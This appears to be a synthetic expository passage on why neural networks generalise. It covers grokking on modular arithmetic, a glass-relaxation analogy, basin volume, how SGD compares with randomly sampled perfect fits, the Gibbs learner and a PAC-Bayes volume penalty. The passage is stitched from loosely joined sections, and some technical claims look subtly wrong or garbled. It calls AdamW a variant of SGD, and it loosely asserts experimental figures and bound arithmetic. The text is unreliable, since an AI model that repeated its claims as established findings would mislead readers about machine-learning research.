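In some tasks, a network fits its training data early but generalises only after much more training. This is called *grokking*, and it is often studied with modular arithmetic (arithmetic on remainders). According to *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, the typical network with low training loss generalises better than a trained one, by an especially large margin in these tasks. The paper proposes that gradient methods reduce the loss too quickly and get stuck among solutions that do not generalise, much as a liquid that cools too fast becomes a glass.

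Fan and colleagues found that during grokking, the basin around the network shrank steadily as its test accuracy rose. Good solutions could still have the larger total volume if they lie in a very large number of small basins.

Two networks with the same test accuracy can also differ in other ways. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks sampled from the high-volume region with networks trained by AdamW, another variant of SGD, on modular arithmetic. Both groups learned the task and then had to memorise new, noisy data. The sampled networks kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while the trained networks fell to about 75%. Test accuracy alone therefore does not show that training has produced a typical perfect fit.

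### Treating training as a uniform choice

Peleg and Hein's experiment with 500 random fits directly tests the assumption that training is equally likely to choose any perfect fit. If the assumption held, further training would leave the average accuracy at about 82.5%, but SGD raised it to 95%, so the assumption is wrong for that network and training set. Mingard and colleagues found the closest agreement between SGD and random fits in experiments with 10,000 images, but they used an approximation for the random fits.

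The Gibbs learner's average error is only a rough guide to the error of a trained network. SGD generalised better than random fits in all of Pakman and colleagues' tests and in Peleg and Hein's tests with proper initialisation, but Yang and colleagues found that it generally did worse than typical networks with low training loss. We therefore cannot assume that the Gibbs learner's error is an upper limit on a trained network's error, or that a density fitted to the learning curves of trained networks, as in the beta model, describes random fits.

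When SGD finds unusually good fits, a PAC-Bayes bound based on volume gets worse, because it includes a penalty for choosing from a small part of the version space. With 600 examples and a part that holds $10^{-40}$ of the volume, the penalty is at least 15 percentage points, even if every classifier in that part generalises very well. Avoiding the penalty would require a prior, chosen before seeing the data, that gives more weight to the kind of fit SGD finds.
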